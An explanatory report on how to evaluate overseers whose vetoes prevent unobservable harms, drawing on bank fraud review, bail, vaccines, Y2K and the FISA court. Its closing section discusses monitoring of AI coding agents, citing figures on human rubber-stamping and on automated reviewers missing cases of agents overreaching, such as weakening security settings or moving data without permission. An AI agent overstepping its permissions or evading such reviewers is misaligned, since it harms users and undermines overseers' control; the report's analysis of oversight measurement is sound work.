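# How to judge human overseers when the harms they prevented cannot be observed

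## Why a prevented harm leaves no record

Many organisations give someone the authority to approve or block proposed actions one at a time. Such a person is an *overseer*, and a decision to block an action is a *veto*. A fraud analyst at a bank holds a payment or lets it through. A content moderator decides whether a queued post appears. A bail judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, and an engineer in charge of an AI agent may have to approve each command before the agent runs it.

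Whoever employs an overseer will want to know whether the overseer is any good. The obvious method is to compare the decisions with what happened afterwards, and for approvals it works tolerably well. After a veto, though, nothing happens, which was the point of the veto. If the analyst stops a payment, nobody learns whether the money was on its way to a thief or to a plumber. An analyst who stopped twenty thefts and an analyst who stopped twenty plumbers' bills leave the same trace. (At the scale of a whole country, people call a version of this the preparedness paradox.)

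### Four results, two of them visible

In this report, a proposed action is *harmful* if allowing it would cause harm despite any safeguards that come after the overseer, and harmless otherwise. The overseer can allow or block either kind of action, so there are four possible results.

| | Harmful action | Harmless action |
|---|---|---|
| **Approved** | Missed harm: the damage happens and usually comes to light | Correct approval: the benefit arrives |
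| **Vetoed** | Prevented harm: nothing happens | False veto: nothing happens |

An auditor can find out whether an approved action causes harm by waiting, but no amount of waiting shows whether a vetoed action would have caused harm. The auditor can therefore count the vetoes but can't tell how many of them prevented harm. Researchers call such data *selectively labelled* because outcomes appear only for cases that received one of the two decisions. In the bail example of *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), a court learns whether a defendant would have skipped a hearing only if the judge releases that defendant.

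The benefit lost to a mistaken veto is as invisible as the harm prevented by a good one. When an overseer blocks a payment, a customer trying to pay a plumber may complain, but so may a thief, so a complaint doesn't show what the payment was for.

### One action, two potential outcomes

In statistics, every action has two *potential outcomes* before the overseer decides, one that would follow approval and one that would follow a veto. The effect of the veto is the difference between them. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, writes Y_t(u) and Y_c(u) for the responses of a unit *u* to a treatment *t* and a control *c*, so the effect on that unit is Y_t(u) − Y_c(u). Nobody can observe both responses for the same unit, which Holland named the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. For example, a fourth-grader who spends the year on a new arithmetic programme has no score for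 that same year in the old one.

An overseer either approves or vetoes each action, so an auditor can observe only one of its two potential outcomes. Vetoes are harder to judge than approvals because everyone knows in advance what a veto leads to. If a payment never leaves the bank, for example, nobody is robbed and nobody is paid. An auditor reviewing an approval can therefore compare what happened with what a veto would have led to, but an auditor reviewing a veto doesn't learn what approval would have led to.

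Filling in an outcome this way is an assumption, which Holland illustrates with a light switch. A person who flicks the switch feels sure of having seen what happens with and without the flick, but only because they assume the room would otherwise have stayed dark. If the bulb had been flickering all evening, they would no longer be sure. The overseer's assumption can also be wrong. The thief may try a second bank, and a defendant in jail may lose a job, a harm the veto itself causes.

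Holland describes two general ways around the problem. One, the "scientific solution", assumes that things are alike. For example, if a piece of laboratory equipment behaves today as it did yesterday, yesterday's reading can replace the missing one. For an overseer, this would mean finding an approved action that closely resembles the vetoed one and using its outcome. But the overseer presumably had a reason for approving one and vetoing the other. If the reason was good, the two actions were not alike, and the auditor is still trying to find out whether it was good.

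The "statistical solution" estimates an average effect over a population instead of the effect in a single case, using some units to learn the average outcome under *t* and different units to learn it under *c*. The accuracy of the estimate depends on how units come to receive *t* or *c*. Overseers veto actions because they look dangerous, so the approved actions are a poor guide to what the vetoed ones would have done. Holland says that both solutions rest on assumptions that nobody can test directly. In practice, an organisation needs to work out which of these assumptions it can make true by design.

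### Two overseers with the same record

Suppose overseers A and B have identical records for the year. Each reviewed 1,000 actions, vetoed 60, and approved 940, five of which turned out to be harmful.

Now suppose we could see which actions were harmful. A's caseload had 25 harmful actions, and A stopped 20 of them. B's caseload had only five, and B stopped none of them. All 60 of B's vetoes blocked harmless actions. Four measures show the difference.

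| Measure | Definition | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Share of harmful actions among all actions that reach the overseer | 25/1,000 = 2.5% | 5/1,000 = 0.5% |
| Catch rate | Share of harmful actions that the overseer vetoes | 20/25 = 80% | 0/5 = 0% |
| False-veto rate | Share of harmless actions that the overseer vetoes | 40/975 = 4.1% | 60/995 = 6.0% |
| Veto precision | Share of vetoed actions that would have been harmful | 20/60 = 33% | 0/60 = 0% |

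Calculating any of these requires *x*, the number of harmful actions among the 60 vetoes. The record is consistent with any whole number from 0 to 60. Since the overseer missed five harms, the catch rate is *x*/(*x* + 5), which ranges from 0% at *x* = 0 to 92% at *x* = 60. Veto precision could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, and the base rate anywhere from 0.5% to 6.5%.

The 92% is only an upper limit on the share of harms the overseer prevented, and an overseer can raise it by vetoing more. With 200 vetoes and the same five missed harms, it would be 200/205, or 98%, even if every extra veto had blocked something harmless.

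When an alarm warns of a harm without preventing it, evaluators can count both the cases it caught and the cases it missed. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) cites an outside evaluation of the Epic Sepsis Model, a warning system that many hospitals use. The model missed 67% of the patients who had sepsis, while raising alerts on 18% of all hospitalised patients. The evaluators could calculate that it caught the other 33% because doctors can diagnose sepsis whether or not an alarm has sounded. If each alert had prevented the sepsis, the evaluators could have counted only the cases the model missed.

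### Where to draw the line

An overseer rarely knows that an action is harmful. The evidence in the case suggests some probability *p*, and the overseer has to decide how much risk is too much. Let a harmless action bring a benefit *B* if it goes ahead, and let a harmful one bring a loss *H* (the italic *B* is an amount, overseer B a person). A veto brings nothing either way. Approving is then worth (1 − *p*) × *B* − *p* × *H* on average, and the overseer should veto when that is negative:

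*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *B*, which rearranges to *p* > *B*/(*B* + *H*).

The right-hand side is the best *threshold*, the probability of harm above which an overseer should veto an action. With *B* = 1 and *H* = 20, it is 1/21, or about 4.8%. At this threshold, a good overseer will veto many actions that are probably fine, so an overseer may be doing the job right even if most of its vetoes are false, as two-thirds of A's were.

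Doctors face the same choice when deciding whether to treat a patient who may be ill, a problem well known from Pauker and Kassirer's *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). Their physician can also order a test first, so the decision needs two thresholds, and the physician tests when the probability of illness falls between them. An overseer who can phone the customer before deciding has the same three options.

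We can use the same two values to calculate what A and B each contributed. Each let through 935 harmless actions and five harmful ones, for a visible yield of 935 − 100 = 835. Without an overseer, A's caseload would have yielded 975 − 500 = 475, so A added 360. B's would have yielded 995 − 100 = 895, so B made things worse by 60. In general, if *x* of the 60 vetoed actions were harmful, the vetoes are worth 20*x* − (60 − *x*), which is positive when *x* is at least three. The record is compatible with any *x* from 0 to 60, so their worth could range from a loss of 60 to a gain of 1,200.

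### Skill and threshold

Two overseers can veto different numbers of actions because they read the evidence differently, or because they read it the same way but tolerate different amounts of risk. *Skill* is how well an overseer tells harmful actions from harmless ones. It is separate from the overseer's *threshold*, which is how much risk an action must carry before the overseer vetoes it.

To separate skill from threshold, suppose A sorts the 1,000 actions into four piles based on the evidence. Twenty look alarming, and 14 of those are harmful. Forty look odd, with six harmful. A hundred look slightly off, with three harmful, and the remaining 840 look ordinary, with two harmful. The risks in the piles are 70%, 15%, 3% and about 0.2%, so a threshold of 4.8% means vetoing the first two piles, as A did. The table keeps A's sorting skill fixed and changes only the threshold.

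| Policy | Vetoes | Catch rate | False-veto rate | Missed harms | Gain over approving everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | 0 | 0% | 0% | 25 | 0 |
| Veto above 50% risk | 20 | 56% | 0.6% | 11 | 274 |
| Veto above 4.8% risk | 60 | 80% | 4.1% | 5 | 360 |
| Veto above 1% risk | 160 | 92% | 14.1% | 2 | 323 |
| Veto everything | 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 0 | −475 |

A manager who looks only at missed harms will prefer the overseer who missed two to the one who missed five, and will rank an overseer who vetoes everything highest. Catch rate alone gives the same ranking. Veto precision favors overseers who veto only the clearest cases. It is 70% for the overseer who acts only on alarming cases and 33% for A, who does more good. None of these numbers measures skill by itself, because an overseer can change each of them by moving the threshold for a veto. A fair comparison needs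 both the catch rate and the false-veto rate, along with some idea of how bad each kind of error is.

An overseer who ignores the evidence has no skill, whatever their threshold for a veto. This can take the form of the *reflexive veto*, given with little regard to the evidence in the case, or *rubber-stamping*, which is approval with little or no examination. The first is too strict and the second too lax, but in both the decision depends little on the case. Someone who vetoes 6% of actions at random will, on average, veto 6% of the harmful ones and 6% of the harmless ones, and someone who vetoes 90% at random will veto 90% of each. When the catch rate equals the false-veto rate, the overseer's vetoes add no information, and veto precision equals the base rate.

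B fits this description. Sixty vetoes made at random across B's caseload would have missed all five harmful actions about 73% of the time. Bad luck is a poor alternative explanation, because an overseer who catches harmful actions 80% of the time would miss all five about once in three thousand tries. B also vetoed no more often than A, so a modest veto count does not rule out reflexive vetoing.

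Which of the two vices is worse depends on the stakes and the base rate. An overseer with no evidence should approve everything if the base rate is below the threshold and veto everything if it is above. A's base rate is 2.5% and the threshold is 4.8%, so approving everything is clearly better than vetoing everything. If the loss *H* rises from 20 to 100, the threshold drops to 1%, and vetoing all 1,000 actions beats approving them all by 1,525. A still does better by using the evidence to veto only the first three piles, which beats approving everything by 2,163. An organisation that fears catastrophe may therefore have reason to tolerate an overseer who vetoes everything, though it would still gain by finding one who examines the evidence.

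### Harms that arrive late

A count of missed harms, such as the five above, often includes only those found to date. A cardholder may take weeks to notice a fraudulent charge, and a flaw that an engineer approves may sit in a program for years before anyone exploits it. Some harms never surface, and others are never traced back to the approval.

If five more of A's approvals had been harmful without anyone noticing, A's true catch rate would be 20/30, or 67%, instead of 80%. The ceiling an auditor could calculate with full knowledge of the approvals would fall from 92% to 60/70, or 86%. An early review therefore overstates every overseer's performance, especially when the harms in their work are slow to appear. Later reviews can correct some of this error for approvals as more harms come to light, but not for vetoes.

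### When a later safeguard would have worked

The definition of a harmful action includes the phrase "given the safeguards that come after the overseer", and philosophers have argued for decades about the sort of case this phrase covers. In one example, which Hitchcock (2003) credits to Michael McDermott in *Of Humean Bondage*, a fielder catches a cricket ball that would otherwise have hit a wall in front of a window. McDermott found that most people at first say the catch did not prevent the window from breaking. He could change their minds by arguing that the fielder and the wall between them surely kept the window safe, and the ball never reached the wall, so the credit must belong to the fielder. Hitchcock is not persuaded, because reminding people that the wall left no chance of a breakage sways them just as easily the other way.

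John Collins observed in *Preemptive Prevention* (2000) that our readiness to credit someone with preventing a harm depends on what else would have prevented it. By Hitchcock's account, Collins found that we more readily credit a fielder who catches a ball with saving a window if the backup is a second fielder than if it is a wall, and least readily if the window is on the moon and gravity would have stopped the ball. Collins's explanation is that we consider how far-fetched it would be for the backup to fail, and a second fielder might well drop the ball.

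Whether people think a harm was prevented also depends on how the case is described. Collins, Hall and Paul (2004), in *Counterfactuals and Causation*, report Tim Maudlin's suggestion that if we think of the window and the person standing ready behind the catcher as a single system, a "protected window", the catch no longer seems to prevent anything. Northcott (2021), in *Pre-emption cases may support, not undermine, the counterfactual theory of causation*, asked samples of about 40 people to rate claims about such cases from 1 (strongly agree) to 7 (strongly disagree). People disagreed that a fielder who caught a baseball flying towards the moon had kept it from getting there, with a mean of 5.80. In another case, two meteorites were falling towards a window, and people agreed that the first to arrive caused it to shatter, although the second would have done so a moment later; the mean was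 2.24. Northcott argues that the cases share a structure and that people answered differently because of the framing. The samples are small, but a bank would be unwise to base its analysts' bonuses on a committee's judgment of who deserves credit, since that judgment may depend on how the cases are described.

For an overseer, the second fielder might be a colleague who reviews large payments, and the wall a hard limit in the bank's software. We can then measure Collins's far-fetchedness as the chance that the later safeguard fails. If the colleague lets through one dangerous payment in four, the average loss from a dangerous payment falls from 20 to 5. The first overseer should then stop a payment when the chance that it is dangerous, judged before the colleague's review, is above 1/6 (about 17%) rather than 1/21. If the software limit never fails, a payment it would block can do no harm,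 so stopping that payment is a false veto.

This way of counting suits an employer who wants to know what would change if the overseer left, but it is less suited to judging the overseer as a person. Talbert (2012), in *Praise and Prevention*, argues that someone can prevent an outcome that had no chance of occurring, and can deserve praise for it, when their willing and intentional act explains why it did not occur. An analyst who spots a forged invoice has judged well even if a software limit would have blocked the payment a minute later.

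The counting also goes wrong when an employer applies it to two overseers separately. If each would reliably have caught whatever the other let through, removing either one alone would change nothing, so an employer who assesses them one at a time could dismiss both. The overseers can make the same mistake, each relaxing because the other is there. The first overseer's higher threshold was justified by the colleague's one-in-four failure rate, but that rate holds only if the colleague is still reading the files.

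## Estimating prevented harm across whole populations

Public health officials face the same problem as overseers, but on a larger scale. A vaccinated child who stays healthy might have stayed healthy anyway, and examining the child cannot show whether the vaccine made the difference. Officials therefore compare groups, which Holland called the statistical solution. Suppose a disease kills 50 people in every 100,000 in towns without a vaccine, and 30 in every 100,000 in similar towns that have one. The vaccine saved about 20 people per 100,000, though nobody can know which 20. *Contribution of vaccination to improved survival and health* estimates that vaccination against 14 pathogens averted 154 million deaths between 1974 and 2024.

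The comparison only works if the groups differ in the measure and in little else. The British epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose pointed out in 1985 that if everyone smoked 20 cigarettes a day, researchers who compared lung cancer patients with healthy people would find only differences in susceptibility, and would conclude that lung cancer was a genetic disease. They would need a population that smoked less to find the effect of smoking. Similarly, a bank whose analysts all follow the same rulebook may learn who applies the rules best by comparing them, but it can't learn whether the rules prevent fraud unless it also looks at another bank, or another year, with different rules.

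### Rose's prevention paradox

In 1981 Rose wrote that a measure which "brings much benefit to the population offers little to each participating individual", and he called this the prevention paradox. Seat belts, one of his examples, save many lives, but almost everyone who wears one today would have got home safely without it.

The paradox is strongest when most of the harm occurs among people at low risk. Rose illustrated this with figures on Down's syndrome. The risk was 0.7 per 1,000 births for mothers under 30 and at least 13 per 1,000 for mothers of 40 and over. But because the younger mothers had 78% of all births, they had 51% of the babies with Down's syndrome, while the mothers of 40 and over had 13%. A programme that focused on the mothers at highest risk would miss most of the cases.

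Rose thought that this made prevention a thankless job for doctors, since its "success is marked by a non-event". He also concluded that if each person can expect only a small benefit, a small side effect may cancel it. In a World Health Organization trial, the cholesterol-lowering drug clofibrate seems to have killed more people than it saved, even though its fatal complication rate was only about one per 1,000 a year.

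The same arithmetic applies to an overseer's vetoes. With the 4.8% threshold from the earlier example, an overseer should veto an action that has a 10% risk of being harmful. On average, 100 such vetoes would prevent ten harms worth 20 each and forgo 90 benefits worth 1 each, for a net gain of 110. An auditor who could learn whether each veto prevented harm would find a veto precision of only 10%, even though the overseer had decided correctly every time. After 20 such vetoes, there is a 12% chance that none of them prevented harm.

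Low precision therefore doesn't prove bad judgement, but it can be too low. If fewer than 4.8% of an overseer's vetoed actions would have been harmful, the vetoes gave up more in benefits than they prevented in losses, as in the clofibrate case. Precision above 4.8% doesn't show that every veto was worthwhile, because it is an average. When A's threshold fell to 1% in the earlier example, A vetoed 160 actions, of which 23 were harmful, a precision of 14%. Yet the last hundred of those vetoes, at 3% risk each, prevented losses of 60 and gave up benefits of 97.

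### The preparedness paradox

During the COVID-19 pandemic, many people used "prevention paradox" for a different idea, properly called the preparedness paradox. A government prepares for a disaster, the preparations work, little damage follows, and people conclude that the danger was never serious. For example, land behind a good levee stays dry for decades, so people come to think it is safe from floods and build houses on it.

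Rose's paradox would remain even if everyone knew how much harm a measure had prevented, because the benefit is spread across so many people that each can expect to gain little. Someone who knew exactly how many lives seat belts save would still expect little benefit from wearing one this afternoon. The preparedness paradox, by contrast, is a mistaken inference that would disappear if people could see what would have happened without the preparations.

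Overseer A's manager could easily make this mistake by looking at the five known harms and deciding that the job hardly needs doing. But B, who stopped nothing, has the same record and could also claim to be an unappreciated success. The paradox explains why a quiet year doesn't show that an overseer was unnecessary, but it isn't evidence that the overseer was necessary. To find that out, somebody has to estimate how much harm would have occurred that year without the overseer.

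### Deaths averted by COVID-19 vaccines

COVID-19 vaccination is a good test of such estimates because several teams estimated the harm prevented by the same programme. The simplest method compares vaccinated people with people not yet vaccinated. As *Defining and Estimating Outcomes Directly Averted by a Vaccination Program* describes it, researchers take the difference between the two groups' death rates each day or week, multiply it by the number of vaccinated people still alive, and add up the results. If ten per million unvaccinated people and two per million vaccinated people die in one week, vaccinating five million people averted 40 deaths that week.

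Comparing vaccinated people with unvaccinated people leaves out those whom vaccination protected indirectly. If vaccinated people pass on the virus less often, their unvaccinated neighbours are safer too, so the comparison group has already received part of the benefit. To count the whole benefit, researchers need a comparable population with no vaccine, which they have to simulate because one may not exist.

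*Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (Watson, Barnsley and colleagues, 2022) estimates how many deaths vaccines prevented in 185 countries and territories, excluding China. Its model simulates how people in each age group become infected, fall ill, recover and lose immunity. The team fitted the model to each country's death figures to infer how many people each infected person would have infected, at each point in time, if nobody had been immune. They then simulated the epidemic again with the same pattern of transmission but no vaccines, and subtracted the deaths in the fitted run from those in the run without vaccines.

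Based on officially reported deaths, the model estimated 18.1 million deaths without vaccines in the year from 8 December 2020, of which vaccination averted 14.4 million. Many countries register deaths poorly, so the team also used excess mortality, the number of deaths above those expected in a normal year. This raised the estimates to 31.4 million deaths without vaccines and 19.8 million deaths averted.

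Three years later, John Ioannidis of Stanford University and colleagues estimated that COVID vaccination had saved 2.5 million lives, according to EATG's news report *New study shows millions saved by COVID vaccination*. They used a static calculation, which takes the number of vaccinated people in each age group who catch the virus and multiplies it by the share who would have died without the vaccine, and then by the share of those deaths that the vaccine prevents. If a million vaccinated people in an age group catch a virus that would have killed 1% of them without the vaccine, and the vaccine prevents 60% of those deaths, it saves 6,000 lives. The number of infections is an input, so the calculation leaves out any lives the vaccine saved by preventing infections in other people.

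| | Watson and colleagues | Ioannidis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Period | December 2020 to December 2021 | 2020 to 2024 |
| Method | Simulated epidemic with and without vaccines | Static calculation |
| Deaths averted | 14.4 million (reported deaths) or 19.8 million (excess deaths) | 2.5 million |
| Range | 13.7–15.9 million or 19.1–20.4 million | 1.4–4.0 million |
| Doses per death averted | About 385 or 280 | 5,400 |

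The higher study covers one year and the lower one about four, so the disagreement is larger than it appears from the totals. The ranges are also far apart. Each reflects uncertainty about one model's inputs, so a reader who saw only "19.1–20.4 million" could easily think the true figure was known to within a few per cent.

Benjamin, Barnsley and colleagues (2026) attribute the gap to method in *Global return-on-investment of COVID-19 vaccines in the first year*, which shares two authors with the 2022 study. They argue that static models leave out the effect on transmission and that the studies with lower estimates count only deaths recorded as COVID-19. Both points are fair, but they don't seem to explain the whole gap. Watson and colleagues estimated that 79% of the deaths averted came from direct protection. If the same share applies to their lower figure, which uses only reported deaths,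 direct protection alone averted about 11 million deaths, more than four times the 2.5 million.

The rest of the gap between the estimates must come from what each team assumed about how many people would catch the virus, how deadly it was, and how well the vaccines worked. Ioannidis said the early estimates overstated the vaccines' effectiveness, did not account enough for how it waned, and relied on less credible fatality rates. But to produce the lower estimate, Ioannidis and his colleagues had to combine different vaccines, doses and national policies, which they conceded could cause "substantial uncertainty and bias", according to a news article on the blog Awesome Capital (2025).

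The estimates also depend on assumptions about behaviour. Many countries reopened in 2021 because people had been vaccinated. In Watson and colleagues' simulated world without vaccines, people return to offices and restaurants on the same dates despite the mounting deaths. Real people would presumably have stayed at home and real governments would have reimposed restrictions, so some of the deaths the model credits vaccines with preventing would have been prevented by longer lockdowns instead. The team did not adjust for this, because nobody knows how people would have reacted, and they say that the results depend heavily on the imagined alternative. As a result, the vaccines appear to do the most good in rich countries that relaxed their restrictions, and less in places such as New Zealand that kept the virus out.

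Other teams' global figures are mostly nearer the lower end. Benjamin and colleagues cite an estimate of 4.1 million from a regression on reported cases, and CIDRAP's *Global COVID vaccination saved 2.4 million lives in first 8 months* reports an estimate for 141 countries. Local estimates vary even more. *Estimating behavioural relaxation induced by COVID-19 vaccines in the first months* estimates that vaccination reduced deaths by about 1% in London and 51% in São Paulo. São Paulo had vaccinated 78% of its people, compared with 61% in London, but the cities also differed in timing, circulating variants and restrictions.

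All the global estimates put the number of people saved by the vaccines in the millions, which is enough to justify the programme, but we can't tell from them whether it was nearer two million or twenty. An auditor estimating how much money a fraud team saved a bank must similarly assume what would have happened without the team. The team will seem indispensable if the auditor assumes that thieves would have sent far more forged invoices once they noticed that nobody was checking. It will seem much less necessary if the auditor assumes that the bank would have tightened its software after its first losses.

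### The year-2000 repairs

Many older computer programs stored the year as two digits, so they couldn't distinguish 2000 from 1900. By common estimates, governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars finding and repairing such programs before 1 January 2000. Few serious failures followed. Many people concluded that the danger had been imaginary, while programmers replied that their work had prevented it. Few serious failures would be expected in either case, so the outcome alone couldn't show who was right.

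Sceptics made a better argument by pointing out that Italy, Russia and South Korea had started late and spent much less, but also had a quiet January. This compares populations, like the comparison between towns with and without a vaccine. If the repairs had prevented a catastrophe, the countries that spent less on them should have had at least a small one.

The argument is strong against the most expensive precautions but weaker against the repairs as a whole. Some of the countries that did little depended less on computers. They also used much of the same commercial software as everyone else, which its makers had already corrected for more worried customers. A country could therefore get some of the benefit without paying for it, much as an unvaccinated person does from vaccinated neighbours. Some flaws, such as an error in a payroll printout, could also be repaired cheaply after they caused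 trouble, but waiting for a failure would be a poor policy for a power station.

A few failures showed the harm that unrepaired date errors could cause. A computer at a hospital laboratory in Sheffield miscalculated the ages of pregnant women for several months in 2000, and 154 of them received wrong estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. This case proves that the problem was real, but we can't infer from it how many others the repairs prevented.

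Unlike most overseers, programmers preparing for the year 2000 could observe the harm their repairs would prevent without anyone suffering it. They could copy a program to a test machine, set its clock forward, and see whether the program crashed. An engineer who vetoes an AI agent's command could sometimes do the same by running the command on a copy of the system, but a bail judge cannot test in advance what a defendant would do if released.

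### What voters reward

Voters also have to judge officials who prevent harm. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) asked whether Americans reward a president's party for spending before a disaster or after it. They compared federal spending on preparedness and relief with votes, county by county, in the presidential elections from 1988 to 2004.

On average, doubling relief payments before an election raised the incumbent party's vote share by about half a percentage point. The researchers detected no such gain from preparedness spending, although they estimated that each dollar of it avoided about $15 in future damage. That estimate depends on how much damage would have occurred without the spending, which can't be observed. A president who wants votes therefore has more reason to fund relief than preparedness, and federal spending fits that incentive.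 From 1985 to 2010, only 3% of disaster-related money went to preparedness, according to Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021).

The voting figures alone don't establish that the invisibility of prevented harm explains the whole pattern. Relief can arrive as a cheque to a household, while preparedness may mean a stronger culvert that benefits a whole district, and voters may prefer direct payments. Presidents also don't hand out relief at random, and may favour places where they expect it to win votes. Research described by Route Fifty gives some support to the idea that information matters. It found that people opposed preparedness spending because they knew little about its advantages over relief or had misconceptions about them, not because they had never lived through a disaster. If so, publishing even rough estimates of prevented damage might change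 some minds.

### From a programme to a single overseer

An organisation can use the same method on its overseers as a group. Suppose a bank finds a branch that has no overseer but handles cases like those of A and B combined, and that 30 of 2,000 actions there turn out to be harmful. A and B together let through ten harmful actions, so the bank can conclude that they prevented about 20 harms.

The bank should also count the benefits lost when overseers veto harmless actions. This is quite easy for a whole branch, because the bank can compare all the actions that went through. The branch without overseers gains 1,970 from harmless actions and loses 600 from harmful ones, which leaves 1,370. A and B's caseload gains 1,870 and loses 200, which leaves 1,670. Employing them is therefore worth 300 before their wages, and the bank can work this out without knowing whether any particular veto stopped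 a harmful action.

But A was responsible for all 20 prevented harms, and B's false vetoes cost the bank 60. If the bank splits the credit evenly, it credits B with ten prevented harms and a gain of 150. Calculating separately for each overseer doesn't help unless the bank knows that A's caseload contained 25 harmful actions and B's only five. If it assumes 15 each, it again credits each overseer with ten prevented harms.

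Marmot's *Economic and social determinants of disease* illustrates this limit in epidemiology with a study of British civil servants. Age, smoking and employment level explained only 7% of the variation between individuals in deaths from lung cancer, since most smokers die of something else. Yet 95% of the lung cancer deaths were among smokers. The study was therefore conclusive evidence for a campaign against smoking, though it was little help in predicting which smokers would die of lung cancer.

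Chance also makes individual overseers hard to compare, even when their caseloads are alike. If two overseers each receive about 25 harmful actions a year, and one catches 80% while the other catches 60%, the better one will miss about five a year and the other about ten. But in roughly one year in eight, the worse overseer will miss no more than the better one. With a hundred overseers of each kind, the totals would be about 500 and 1,000, and chance could not plausibly reverse them. A bank could compare groups of this size to find out within a year whether a training course raises catch rates from 60% to 80%, but it could not tell which analysts had improved.

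## What approval rates, override rates and review times show

To tell A from B, the bank needs evidence about each analyst separately, and it already has some. Its software records every decision and how long the analyst took to make it. A manager can use these records to work out an overseer's *veto rate*, the share of actions the overseer blocks, and *approval rate*, the share the overseer allows. Where a computer recommends a decision and a person may change it, the manager can also work out an *override rate*, the share of recommendations the person changes. These measures are easy to collect, so people who suspect an overseer of being lax usually look at them first.

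### What goes into a veto rate

An overseer vetoes some harmful actions and some harmless ones, so the veto rate has two parts. If *b* is the base rate, *c* the catch rate and *f* the false-veto rate, then

veto rate = *b* × *c* + (1 − *b*) × *f*.

For A, this is 0.025 × 0.80 + 0.975 × 0.041, or 6%. For B, it is 0.005 × 0 + 0.995 × 0.060, also 6%. The manager knows the left-hand side of the equation but none of the three quantities on the right.

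Suppose an overseer approves 99% of 10,000 actions and vetoes the other 100. Here are four overseers who would fit.

| Overseer | Harmful actions received | Harmful actions vetoed | Harmless actions vetoed | Missed harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect judge of a fairly safe stream | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Good, cautious judge of a very safe stream | 10 | 9 | 91 | 1 |
| Vetoes every hundredth action unread, fairly safe stream | 100 | 1 | 99 | 99 |
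| Vetoes every hundredth action unread, dangerous stream | 2,000 | 20 | 80 | 1,980 |

The approval rate becomes informative when someone knows the base rate from another source. An overseer can't catch more harmful actions than they veto, so the catch rate is at most the veto rate divided by the base rate. If a bank learns from a branch without overseers that 5% of payments are harmful, an analyst who vetoes 1% of similar payments catches at most a fifth of the harmful ones. Missed harms also cap the catch rate, as they did for A and B. In the last row the cap is 100/2,080, or about 5%.

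A high approval rate can therefore show that an overseer is doing a bad job when a lot of harm is getting through, but no approval rate can rule that out. Approval rates also make poor targets. An overseer told to keep approvals high can simply approve more actions, and one with a quota of vetoes can meet it by blocking harmless actions, such as the payment of a plumber's bill.

### A court that almost never refuses

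The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court decides in secret whether the government may wiretap suspected spies and terrorists. Normally only the government's lawyers appear before it. The court approved more than 33,900 applications from 1979 to 2012 and refused 11, according to the Justice Department's annual reports to Congress. Critics called it a rubber stamp because of this 99.97% approval rate.

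Reggie Walton, then the presiding judge, replied in 2013 letters to the Senate Judiciary Committee that the annual figures covered only final applications. The government usually submits a draft first, the court's staff lawyers examine it, and the government may then change or withdraw it if a judge has doubts. The court kept count from July to September 2013 and found that 24.4% of applications had changed substantively because of its questions or actions.

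Since a 2015 change in the law, the federal courts' administrative office has reported each year how many applications the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court modifies. In 2018 the court received 1,318 applications. It granted 985 unchanged, modified 261, refused 42 in part and refused 30 outright. The approval rate was 98% if only outright refusals are excluded, and 75% if modifications and partial refusals are excluded too.

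Judges who never opened the file would not ask for substantive changes, so these figures are good evidence against the charge that judges approve applications without reading them. They are weaker evidence that the judges found the right problems. In December 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general reported at least 17 significant errors and omissions in four applications to wiretap Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's campaign. The court had approved all four. The inspector general then sampled 29 other applications and found errors or poorly supported facts in all 25 whose supporting files he could check. The department later told the court that almost all of these were immaterial. But a judge who hears only the government's side can question what an application contains far more easily than what the government left out.

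The court may also do good that a count of changes would not include. Government lawyers who expect a careful reading have a reason not to draft weak applications. In that case a stricter court would receive safer applications and its approval rate could rise, but a court that deterred nobody would also have a high approval rate.

If Congress rewarded refusals, the judges could stop warning the government about weak drafts and refuse the final versions instead. The approval rate would fall without any change in who was wiretapped. If Congress rewarded modifications, they could ask for more small ones.

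### Ethics boards and the rules they follow

In the United States, institutional review boards must approve most federally funded or regulated research on people before it begins. A board can send a proposal back for changes instead of rejecting it, so its rejection rate is a poor measure of how much harm it prevents.

*Institutional Review Boards* (2023), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that federal agencies inspected few of the roughly 2,300 boards each year. Inspectors checked whether boards followed the regulations, but the agencies had no agreed way to assess whether the boards protected people. The office recommended that the Department of Health and Human Services bring together interested parties to examine how this might be measured. The department accepted the recommendation, which came almost 50 years after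 Congress had put the boards into law and did not propose a particular measure.

An inspection can expose a review board that doesn't meet or keeps no records. But judging a board by its compliance rewards good paperwork. If a university judges its board by how many days it takes to reach a decision, the board has a reason to approve quickly and ask for little. Neither measure depends much on whether the board noticed that a study's dose was too high.

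### Approval rates for AI agents

Programmers now do a similar job many times a day. A coding agent is an AI system that writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. In its more cautious settings, it asks the user for permission before it acts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of its agent, Claude Code, accept 93% of these requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a figure of 97%.

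Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users approve by reflex, though it acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. The second point weakens the first, because if only one command in a hundred is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99%. The increase in the approval rate also doesn't prove that users have become less careful, since agents may have become safer or the mix of prompts may have changed.

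OpenAI uses an AI system to review actions by its agent Codex, and this reviewer approves a larger share than Claude Code's users do. It approves 99.1% of the actions Codex refers to it, according to *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026). Yet it refused 90.3% of invented cases in which an agent overreached, for example by weakening security settings or moving data without permission. If it catches the same share of real cases, then at most about 1% of the referred actions are harmful in this way, since it vetoes only 0.9%. If real cases are harder to spot than invented ones, more harmful actions could be getting through.

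In early tests published by Anthropic, its automated reviewer blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases of an agent overreaching. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could easily be anywhere from 9% to 30%. If one action in 1,000 were harmful, then at the measured error rates the reviewer would veto about 0.5% of actions (0.001 × 0.83 + 0.999 × 0.004), and only about one veto in six would be correct. The two error rates are much more useful than an approval rate because a manager can combine them with any plausible base rate of harmful actions to estimate how many vetoes are correct.

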